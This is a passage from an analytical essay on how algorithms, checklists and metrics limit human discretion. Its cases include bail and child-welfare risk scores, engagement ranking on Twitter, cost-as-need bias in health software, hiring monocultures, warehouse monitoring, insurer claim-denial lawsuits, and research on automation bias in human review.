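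The trial never let the algorithm decide alone, because that would have been illegal. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that the children it would have passed over would have been no worse off without a visit. Under plausible assumptions about how much an investigation helps, workers with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that keeping the workers was better, but it doesn't support removing them either.

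The bail judges generally decided from the same report that contained the score, before speaking to the defendant. The social workers heard new allegations and discussed them with colleagues. This difference probably explains much of why the judges mostly wasted their discretion while the social workers seem to have used theirs well, although the two settings differ in many other ways.

### What happened to surgical checklists

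A checklist takes away less discretion than a formula. It makes people confirm that they have taken certain steps but usually leaves the difficult decisions to them. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, none of which covers how to operate. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and the surgeon says what might go wrong.

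Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, in countries as different as Canada and Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. Many health systems then adopted checklists, and the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced its checklist. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

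The first study's design may explain some of the gap. It had no separate control group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could have contributed to the result, and staff knew that researchers were watching them. Ontario's hospitals also started with far fewer deaths, so they had less room to improve. The Ontario figures are compatible with a fall in the odds of death of up to about 20 per cent, but not with anything close to the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues reported.

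The other explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the checklist without carrying out the steps on it. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered, and researchers helped them introduce the checklist. Ontario's hospitals had to report their compliance, and they reported rates well above 90 per cent. A surgical team can tick a box for a conversation it never had, just as ambulance staff could record a false arrival time. Urbach and colleagues had no direct observations from the operating theatres, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

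In a later randomised trial, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in one surgical department after another, in random order, at two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Checklists can evidently help, but if a government orders hospitals to use one, staff may just fill in the form. They need enough discretion, and enough interest, to stop the operation when a check fails.

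### Rationing exceptions

An office that mostly trusts its rule could allow each caseworker a limited number of overrides. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out when a caseworker should use them. In their model, cases arrive one at a time. She sees how much good an override would do in each case and must either use one or save it. The best policy is to use an override if the gain is at least as large as the expected value of having one more later.

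Suppose Marta can make one more exception and has two claims left to decide. In half of all claims the rule is right, so an exception gains nothing. In the other half, an exception gains 10. Saving the exception for the last claim gains 5 on average, so she should use it on the first claim if the gain there is 10.

Now suppose that 50 per cent of claimants would gain nothing from an exception, 45 per cent would gain 1 and 5 per cent would gain 91. The average gain is still 5, but she should no longer use her exception on a gain of 1. She should save it for the rare claimant who would otherwise lose his home. With three claims left instead of two, saving the exception is worth 9.3 instead of 5, because she has two more chances to meet such a claimant rather than one.

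Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, multiplying all the gains by the same amount doesn't change how often she should use her exceptions, because the value of waiting rises in proportion. The shape of the distribution does matter, and in their examples she should be more patient when a few cases have very large gains.

They also examined records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there had no algorithm to override, so the researchers reconstructed their usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it. Caseworkers departed from the rule more often on Mondays than later in the week. When a household would usually have gone to longer-term housing, they were less likely to send it to a basic shelter instead if longer-term places had recently opened up. These findings fit the idea that people ration their discretion,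 but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that staffing and the mix of cases could also explain the Monday pattern.

The model assumes that the caseworker can tell how much good an exception would do, which most of the bail judges could not. A budget for exceptions would limit the damage they did without improving their choices. It could also lead to different decisions in identical cases, since a claimant who arrives after Marta has used her last exception is refused. The small allowance for breaches of the four-hour limit in English emergency departments carried the same risk. An office can reduce this problem by letting caseworkers ask for more exceptions when they can document a decisive fact that the rule leaves out.

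### Feedback and aims that a score leaves out

People are more likely to recognise a good reason to override a rule or algorithm if they find out how their earlier decisions turned out. A bail judge never learns whether someone she jailed would have come back to court. The Colorado teams did not see the hospital records that later showed whether they had passed over a child in danger.

Research on COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, shows that feedback can affect whether people predict as well as an algorithm. *Psychological AI* cites evidence that COMPAS, which uses more than 130 variables, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience, so a complicated score is not necessarily accurate. But the workers in that experiment learned after each answer whether they had been right. When Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated it without that feedback,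 the algorithm did better than the people. Judges work under conditions closer to the second experiment.

Discretion can also be useful when a score predicts well but covers only part of what matters. The Colorado score estimated the chance that a child would end up in care, but the workers had to decide whether a visit would help. A child can be at high risk and gain nothing from another investigation. Bail decisions raise a similar problem wherever judges may consider more than missed hearings and new arrests. A judge might release a man because his children have nobody else to look after them, knowing that he is somewhat more likely to miss court. Anyone who measured only misconduct would count her decision as a mistake. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law did not allow judges to pursue such aims, which made comparing them with the score unusually straightforward.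 More generally, the economist Rambachan writes in a paper quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* that replacing judges with algorithms "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective".

A judge who appeals to wider aims may also be covering for prejudice or carelessness. The Boston housing clerks, for example, could have said that they were looking after elderly tenants. An agency can at least require the judge to name the fact or aim that the score omits, so that someone else can check whether the claim is true and whether the law lets her consider it. A reviewer could check a claim like "His children have nobody else", but not one as vague as "He seemed unreliable".

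## What narrow AI adds to targets and procedures

Managers who want to limit discretion can do a great deal without AI. A court can get most of the benefit of a bail score from a printed table, and Robodebt's basic error was a single division. Narrow AI mostly adds scale. It can search far more options than a person could and measure every act where a supervisor could watch only a few. It also lets an agency or company apply one decision rule to everyone and enforce it without a supervisor.

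Machine learning also requires a target. Marta's managers could record the day count for years without rewarding anyone for it, but training a model means adjusting it until it scores well on a particular measure. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) write in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that deep learning is by definition a process in which "a measure is the target". Somebody therefore has to choose the measure before the system can do anything, and it is tempting to choose something the organisation already records.

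### Searching for what holds attention

A newspaper editor chooses one front page for all readers. A social media company can make a different one for each user every time she opens the app. Twitter, now called X, described how it did this when it published much of its ranking code in the spring of 2023:

1. From hundreds of millions of posts, the system picked about 1,500 candidates for a user, roughly half of them from accounts she followed.
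2. A neural network trained on past behaviour estimated the chance that she would respond to each candidate in any of ten ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it.
3. The system multiplied each chance by a fixed weight and added up the results.
4. It sorted the candidates by score, applied some filters (to avoid long runs of posts by one author, for example) and showed her the top of the list.
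5. Her responses became data for training later versions of the network.

A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. Suppose that a user has a 5 per cent chance of liking a photograph of a friend's dog and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. From these two responses, the photograph scores 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5, or about 0.09. She has a 1 per cent chance of liking an insulting political post and a 3 per cent chance of replying to say how stupid it is. That post scores about 0.41 and ranks above the photograph, although she is five times as likely to like the photograph. The code also had large penalties for posts that she was likely to report or ask to see less often, but few people use those buttons, so the system had much less evidence of what she didn't want.

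Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether users wanted what this kind of ranking gave them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten posts the ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the posts in random order and answered questions about them.

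The ranked posts were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Among political posts, the ranked ones sounded angrier by 0.75 standard deviations, and readers felt angrier by 0.37.

Users were also asked whether they wanted to see posts like these. They rated the ranked posts 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones overall, but rated the ranked political posts 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. The ranking therefore increased engagement, but by users' own ratings it was barely better than a simple list of new posts, and worse for political posts.

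One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting each user's 20 or so posts according to which ones the user said they wanted to see. The new list was less angry and less partisan. It was also less hostile, mainly because it had fewer posts attacking the reader's own side. Posts attacking the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated wishes may give people a more comfortable view of politics without giving them a fairer one. However, the simulation could not add civil posts by opponents from outside those 20 or so.

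The Twitter study's volunteers were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and each comparison captured one moment. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on how much people disliked the other side. Neither those experiments nor the Twitter study could show what happens when authors learn which posts do well and write more like them. The Twitter study's list of newest posts was also partly a product of the ranking, since people often follow accounts that a ranking has shown them.

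AI made this kind of ranking possible, since no staff of editors could estimate ten responses to 1,500 posts for each user in about a second. But the company chose engagement as the goal, as Google did when it treated time spent watching YouTube as a sign that viewers were happier. Users could still switch to the list of newest posts, but those who stayed with the ranking lost an easy way to make their considered preferences count. For example, a user who replied to an insult because she couldn't stand it became more likely to see another.

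### A cost that stood in for illness

Twitter wanted engagement, but in American health care, a company built a model that was good at predicting something its users cared about much less than they thought. Hospitals run programmes that give extra nurses and appointments to patients with complicated needs. Places are expensive, so many hospitals use commercial software to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million Americans a year.

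Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had rare access to the inputs and scores of one widely used product, along with the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

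At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

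The software produced the gap without using race as an input, because its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost the next year as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Sicker people usually cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Black patients may have more trouble getting to appointments, which keeps their costs low even if they are very ill. They may also trust doctors less, and doctors may discriminate against them.

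Ordinary accuracy checks would have missed this, because the model predicted cost well for both groups. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The researchers then trained three models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the label, which is what each model predicted.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
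|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of these labels would have been easy to defend at a meeting, but choosing the last one nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group given first priority for help.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients of its own and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

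Doctors could correct the error case by case, but mostly they didn't. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had filled the same number of places at each level of risk by lottery, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level. Doctors could not control everything about enrolment, but their discretion raised the share of Black patients far less than selecting by predicted health would have.

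The habit of treating cost as need came from insurers and hospitals across the industry, not from the AI, and a clerk who ranked patients by last year's bills would probably have passed over many of the same people. The software spread the habit further and made it look accurate, which made it harder to question. It also made the mistake unusually easy to correct. Changing how thousands of doctors choose patients would take years of persuasion, but a manufacturer can change the label the software predicts for every hospital in its next release.

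### One test for many employers

The same reach can leave people without alternatives. A job applicant benefits from some disagreement between employers, even though inconsistent decisions are usually a fault. If ten employers each reject half of all applicants and judge them independently, about one applicant in a thousand will fail at all ten. If all ten use the same test with the same pass mark, half of all applicants will be rejected everywhere.

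Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied how close real hiring comes to this. They obtained data on 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened with software from one supplier, Pymetrics. The applications went to 156 employers, most with revenues of at least $5 billion a year (Fortune, 2026). They date from 2018 to 2022 (Stanford University, 2026), before employers began using the current generation of language models.

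Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4 per cent for all ten. That is more than chance would produce, and the employers' common supplier may have shut those people out of a large part of the job market. The other 96 per cent got past the software at least once, so the result is far from the extreme case in which a single test decides every application. Pymetrics fitted its models to particular jobs, so an applicant did not face exactly the same rule ten times.

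Racial disparities were more common. Of the applications from Black people, 25.87 per cent were for positions where the software's recommendations had an adverse impact on Black applicants by the standards of American employment law. The figure for Asian applicants was 14.74 per cent. Under the usual rule of thumb, a test has an adverse impact on a group if the group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Such a test can still be lawful if the employer can justify it as relevant to the job. The percentages also don't show whether human recruiters would have been fairer.

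Employers were sharing tests before machine learning. In the 2000s, many American shops and restaurants screened applicants with personality questionnaires from the same few suppliers, and people who failed one tended to fail the next. AI has made screening cheap enough to use on nearly every applicant. According to Stanford HAI, an institute for human-centred AI, 90 per cent of American employers screen with AI, and most of them rely on the same few suppliers. A recruiter can still ignore a recommendation to reject, but with thousands of applications for a post, she has little reason to look for candidates the software ranked at the bottom.

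Everyone who uses the same rule also shares its weaknesses. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-marking software used in at least 22 American states. It gives higher marks for long sentences and a wide vocabulary, and other programs have produced gibberish that earns high marks. A trick that impresses one teacher may annoy the next, but a pupil who finds one that works on the software can use it at any school that has bought the program.

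### Measuring every act

To find out how long a job should take, Frederick Taylor or an assistant had to stand beside a worker and time the work with a stopwatch. In an Amazon warehouse, the worker's scanner does the timing. Software chooses the next item and displays where it is. The worker fetches the item and scans it, which records that the task is done and marks the start of the next one. The software can use these scans to calculate the worker's hourly rate and compare it with the rate managers expect.

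Narrow AI can also measure the time between a worker's tasks. France's data protection authority described three such measures when it fined Amazon's French warehouse company in December 2023. One flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last, on the theory that haste leads to mistakes. Another recorded when a scanner had been idle for ten minutes or more. The third recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes, which could include a trip to the toilet.

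Ride-hailing and delivery companies similarly use apps to supervise drivers who may never meet a manager. The app offers a driver a job and gives her a few seconds to accept. It uses her phone to track her location and how long she takes, then asks the customer to rate her. The company can use her rating, and how often she refuses or cancels jobs, to decide which jobs to offer her and whether she can keep her account. Customers who give four stars out of five are doing some of the supervising, unpaid and perhaps without knowing it.

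These practices have spread well beyond warehouses and delivery. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed more than 6,000 middle managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The survey covered 15 kinds of software that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, including tools that allocate shifts, track the speed of work, analyse the tone of phone calls and set individual targets.

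| | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with at least one tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Firms with tools that instruct | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Firms with tools that monitor | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Firms with tools that evaluate | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

American firms also tend to use many tools together. According to the OECD, 76 per cent of American managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15, while European firms most often had between three and five. Across all the countries, firms were more willing to let software reward good work (23 per cent) than punish bad work (14 per cent).

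About 60 per cent of managers thought that the tools had improved their own decisions, and they credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy. Yet nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools had at least one worry about them. The most common worries were that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28 per cent), that managers could not follow the software's reasoning (27 per cent) and that the tools did not protect workers' health well enough (27 per cent). American managers commonly thought that the tools made decisions less biased, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no difference or more bias.

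The survey counts even a simple electronic timesheet as algorithmic management, and the OECD notes that the tools need not use AI. The 90 per cent rate among American firms therefore doesn't show how many use AI to supervise workers. The survey also asked managers, who have more to gain from such tools than the people they manage. Employees may see the tools differently. In a Finnish survey published by FEPS, a European think tank, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them about its algorithms, or felt able to influence how it used them.

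The managers' report of greater autonomy suggests that software does not take discretion from everyone in a firm, though people often talk as if it does. A manager who can see every worker's speed on one screen may have more choices than before, while the worker has fewer. In most of these cases the AI, where there is any, makes an old policy cheaper to enforce. Employers set quotas and paid by the piece long before anyone could count every scan. But watching people was expensive, which left them some freedom that no employer had decided to grant. A worker could rest for five minutes after a heavy load because the supervisor was at the other end of the building. Cheap measurement removes that freedom without anyone changing a rule.

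### Discipline without a supervisor

A supervisor who notices that someone is slow can decide to do nothing about it. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to American labour officials about a disputed dismissal at a Baltimore warehouse. The lawyer said that the company's system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. The warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in a little over a year. When The Verge published the letter in 2019, Amazon said that supervisors could override the process and denied that it dismissed people automatically.

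Even if supervisors can override the system, automatic warnings change the default. Before, a supervisor could spare a worker whose mother had just died by doing nothing. Now she has to intervene, and she may have to explain why.

In Italy, the food delivery company Deliveroo used a simple score that left riders with no one to explain an absence to. Riders with the best scores could book their shifts first. A rider lost points for reliability if he missed a booked shift or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead, whatever the reason. A rider who fell ill that morning lost as much as one who had changed his mind. Trade unions sued, and in December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system discriminated against riders because it treated absence for a strike or another protected reason like any other absence. The court was not persuaded by the argument that the system was blind to reasons,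 because Deliveroo had made exceptions in a few situations, such as a failure of the app, and so could evidently consider reasons when it chose to.

Deliveroo's score was hardly AI. A clerk could have kept the points in a notebook, and managers in older firms also punished people for being ill. But a clerk who took the rider's call would have heard the reason. For such calls to affect the score, Deliveroo would have had to pay people to answer them and trust their judgement, and its system made this unnecessary. The company's decision to ignore reasons caused the loss of discretion, and the software made it practical to apply that decision to thousands of riders.

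### A forecast that may have become a target

In a dispute over the American insurer UnitedHealth, a predicted number allegedly served as both a target and a procedure. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which let older Americans get their public health insurance from a private company. After leaving hospital, a patient may need some weeks in a nursing facility, and the plan pays only while she needs skilled care every day. The company naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it the following year. Its software, nH Predict, uses data about earlier patients to predict what care a patient will need, including how long she will stay.

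In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth. They allege that it used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to cut off payment. The health news site STAT had reported, citing internal documents, that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm projected, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts.

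A goal like that would leave very little room. Suppose a coordinator looks after 100 patients and the software projects 17 days for each. A one per cent margin is about four hours per stay, or 17 days across all 100 patients if her managers judge her on the total. Three people who each need another week would use up more than that, and she could make up the difference by sending others home early. The forecast could be quite accurate on average and still do harm this way, because patients vary and a target based on the average discourages her from responding to their differences.

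UnitedHealth rejects this account. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a support tool that helps patients and staff plan. It says that care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient qualifies, a doctor reviews the case individually and decides. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 such doctors. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, says the tool is not used to make coverage decisions and that the lawsuit has no merit.

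Both accounts could be partly right. Doctors may have made every refusal, as the company says, while the forecast affected which cases coordinators sent them and how soon. Whether the forecast had this effect depends on what managers asked of coordinators and how they rewarded them, and no court has yet made a finding on it.

The judge dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them, but let two continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing implied in a contract. Both depend on the narrow question of whether UnitedHealth broke a promise, as the plaintiffs say it did, in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions on insurance claims. A magistrate judge's March ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), requires the company to hand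 over documents on how nH Predict works and whether anyone designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the coordinators, but it may withhold the source code and data. The order leaves for later whether UnitedHealth used the tool to decide coverage.

The same order cites a Senate investigation that reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it, because naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, and any of them could have raised the rate.

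Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence about the premiums patients had paid. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs object that UnitedHealth could have raised the defence months earlier.

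American insurers were reviewing nursing stays, and refusing to pay for some, long before 2019. If the plaintiffs are right, the AI gave UnitedHealth a separate target for each patient that looked like a medical opinion about her, which a flat limit of 20 days could not do. Managers would still have been the ones who took away staff's discretion, by telling them to stick to the target. Without that instruction, coordinators could have used the same forecasts to estimate when to book a wheelchair.

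### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The American government has begun to use AI for a similar purpose in traditional Medicare, which it runs itself. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot, planned to last six years, started in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor can ask for approval before the treatment. If she doesn't, a reviewer examines the claim before Medicare pays.

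Technology companies use AI to help carry out the reviews. Their software can compare a request with Medicare's existing coverage rules and approve the easy cases quickly, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. The pilot does not change what Medicare covers, and patients keep their right to appeal.

The companies earn a share of the spending they avert. If a company's share were 10 per cent, it would earn $2,000 by refusing a $20,000 operation and nothing by approving it. The government adjusts the payments based on quality measures and can audit the decisions, which should discourage careless refusals. But the pain of someone who gives up on an operation she needed is harder to measure than averted spending. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks, we would expect careless refusals unless the quality measures are good.

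Private plans have long required prior approval, but traditional Medicare required it for only a few services. The government's new requirement has therefore taken some discretion away from doctors in the six states. AI lowers the cost of checking every request, which makes such a requirement easier to extend to more treatments. The incentive to refuse requests comes from the contract, and a company using clerks and paper files would have it too.

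## Whether a human reviewer keeps any discretion

Medicare's WISeR pilot leaves every refusal to a clinician, and UnitedHealth says it does the same. But the clinician's signature on the file doesn't show whether she decided the case on its particulars or confirmed whatever the software proposed.

Suppose Marta's office keeps its automatic refusals but has her check them before they go out. Mr Hale's refusal appears on her screen with two buttons, "confirm" and "reverse". To exercise any judgement, Marta needs time to look into the case and information that the program lacks, such as what Mr Hale would tell her on the phone. Without that information, she can only repeat the program's comparison of dates. She also needs the authority to reverse the refusal and the freedom to use it without being punished. Finally, she needs skill in judging late forms, which she may lose if she spends years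 watching a program process them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, discusses similar issues in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). It adds that reviewers need suitable intentions and a clear interface.

### Time to open the file

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. It picks out claims where the treatment doesn't match a diagnosis that Cigna accepts for it. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken her 20 hours at that speed. Former Cigna officials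 said that doctors could refuse a claim without opening the patient's file.

Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory". In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (2025), it said PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment, and most patients pay nothing extra even when it refuses a claim. It described PxDx as a simple process for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed without ruling on whether the remaining plaintiffs were right. Courthouse News reports that he dismissed three plaintiffs whose claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx.

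Cigna's reply is mostly about how much harm the refusals did. Cigna may be right that a quick match is good enough for a cheap blood test, but then the doctor adds little to the match. Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm doesn't matter here, because a doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim cannot read a file, even if a clerk with a printed table made the list. The 1.2 seconds is an average, so doctors may have read some claims carefully, but not many.

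Reviewers don't necessarily need much time to use their discretion well. The Colorado social workers seem to have done so with only minutes for each report of child abuse.

### Authority, and the price of using it

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, each with its own kinds of help. A program added up points for 24 facts, such as age, disability and time out of work. About a third of them ended up in the third profile, meant for those furthest from finding a job, and the centres had little to offer them.

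The ministry said the program would only advise clerks, who could accept or refuse its result. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. They rarely did so mainly because they lacked time to consider the result in detail, but also because they feared trouble from their supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

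A clerk could reasonably be afraid to override the program even if her supervisor was fair. As with Marta's risk score, an override that goes wrong stays on file, but a clerk who follows the program and leaves someone without useful help has done nothing unusual. She therefore has less discretion in practice than the regulations give her.

Polish clerks rarely overrode the program, but that doesn't prove they had no discretion. Some may have agreed with its results, and others influenced them beforehand. When someone described their main obstacle to returning to work, the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options, and in some cases clerks adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. If the chosen option produced the profile the clerk wanted, there was no need to override it. In many centres the computer's result was final, while in others clerks treated it as one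 part of a broader assessment.

### Information that the program lacks

A reviewer who sees only the program's own data has to do the program's task better than the program does. Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this can be harder than the reviewer's original job. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

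Reviewers do better when they have information about a case besides the score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about child abuse see a risk score for the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when the system sometimes displayed the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override. They could compare the score with the caller's allegation, which probably helped them notice errors. The study also suggests that people will go to some trouble to override a score when they have a solid reason.

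Policymakers often offer reviewers an explanation of the algorithm, which is a different kind of information. Marta needs to hear about the stairs, and would gain little from learning that a past late form adds 30 points to Mr Hale's score. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones, and another in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at finding its mistakes.

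### Automation bias

Even a well-informed reviewer may defer too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output and do less checking of one's own. It leads to errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because no alarm went off, and errors of commission, when someone follows bad advice despite evidence against it. In one flight simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated warning to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only reduce the engine's power in response to such a warning.

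Green reports that London police officers checking matches from live facial recognition judged them correct at three times the true rate. He also cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people monitoring an algorithm in their experiment were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

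The Polish clerks' behaviour looks like automation bias from outside, but a clerk who is short of time or afraid of her supervisor may press "accept" even if she distrusts the program. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same program, argues that researchers have concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their circumstances. It identifies policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology itself as influences on clerks. Training might make a credulous clerk more sceptical, but it wouldn't help one who has no time to act on her doubts.

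A promising way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's. Marta would decide whether to excuse Mr Hale and only then learn that his score was 82. If she changed her mind, the office would have a record of it, which an ordinary override rate does not provide. This takes more of her time because she has to judge every case herself, and an office that bought the program to save time may not want to give her that time.

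### Skill after the machine arrives

The best-known evidence that people lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they still did without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

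The study was observational, so nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and something other than the software may have changed. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI in London, noted that the total number of examinations, including those with AI, nearly doubled to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Other critics doubted that specialists with decades of practice could lose much skill in three months.

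Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is lower than their unaided rate before the software arrived. They may have become less attentive in general, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. A trial that withdrew the software from some doctors at random could help separate these explanations.

Benefits offices have no detection rate to compare, so a loss of skill would be harder for them to notice. Marta phoned hundreds of claimants and learned from those calls which reasons for lateness are plausible. A new colleague who has only confirmed or reversed refusals on a screen has had no such practice, and could review for years without getting it.

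### Reviewers who go their own way

Outside the laboratory, professionals often pay less attention to algorithms than research on automation bias would suggest. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an unusually large test at a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers had trained two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of applicants, and they chose at random which model's score the officers saw. For those applicants, chance determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower score.

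Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, those whose higher score was displayed were only 0.42 percentage points more likely to get in, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The effect also didn't grow consistently with the size of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues can rule out effects much larger than one percentage point, but only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would still change an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

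The experiment does not establish whether the officers ignored the score or used it while discounting small differences. Their circumstances were also favourable. They were experienced, they could read recommendation letters that the models had not been given, and the university presented the score as a rough signal for directing attention, with no cut-off. Lee and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show whether officers were checking the algorithm in the way policies on human review assume.

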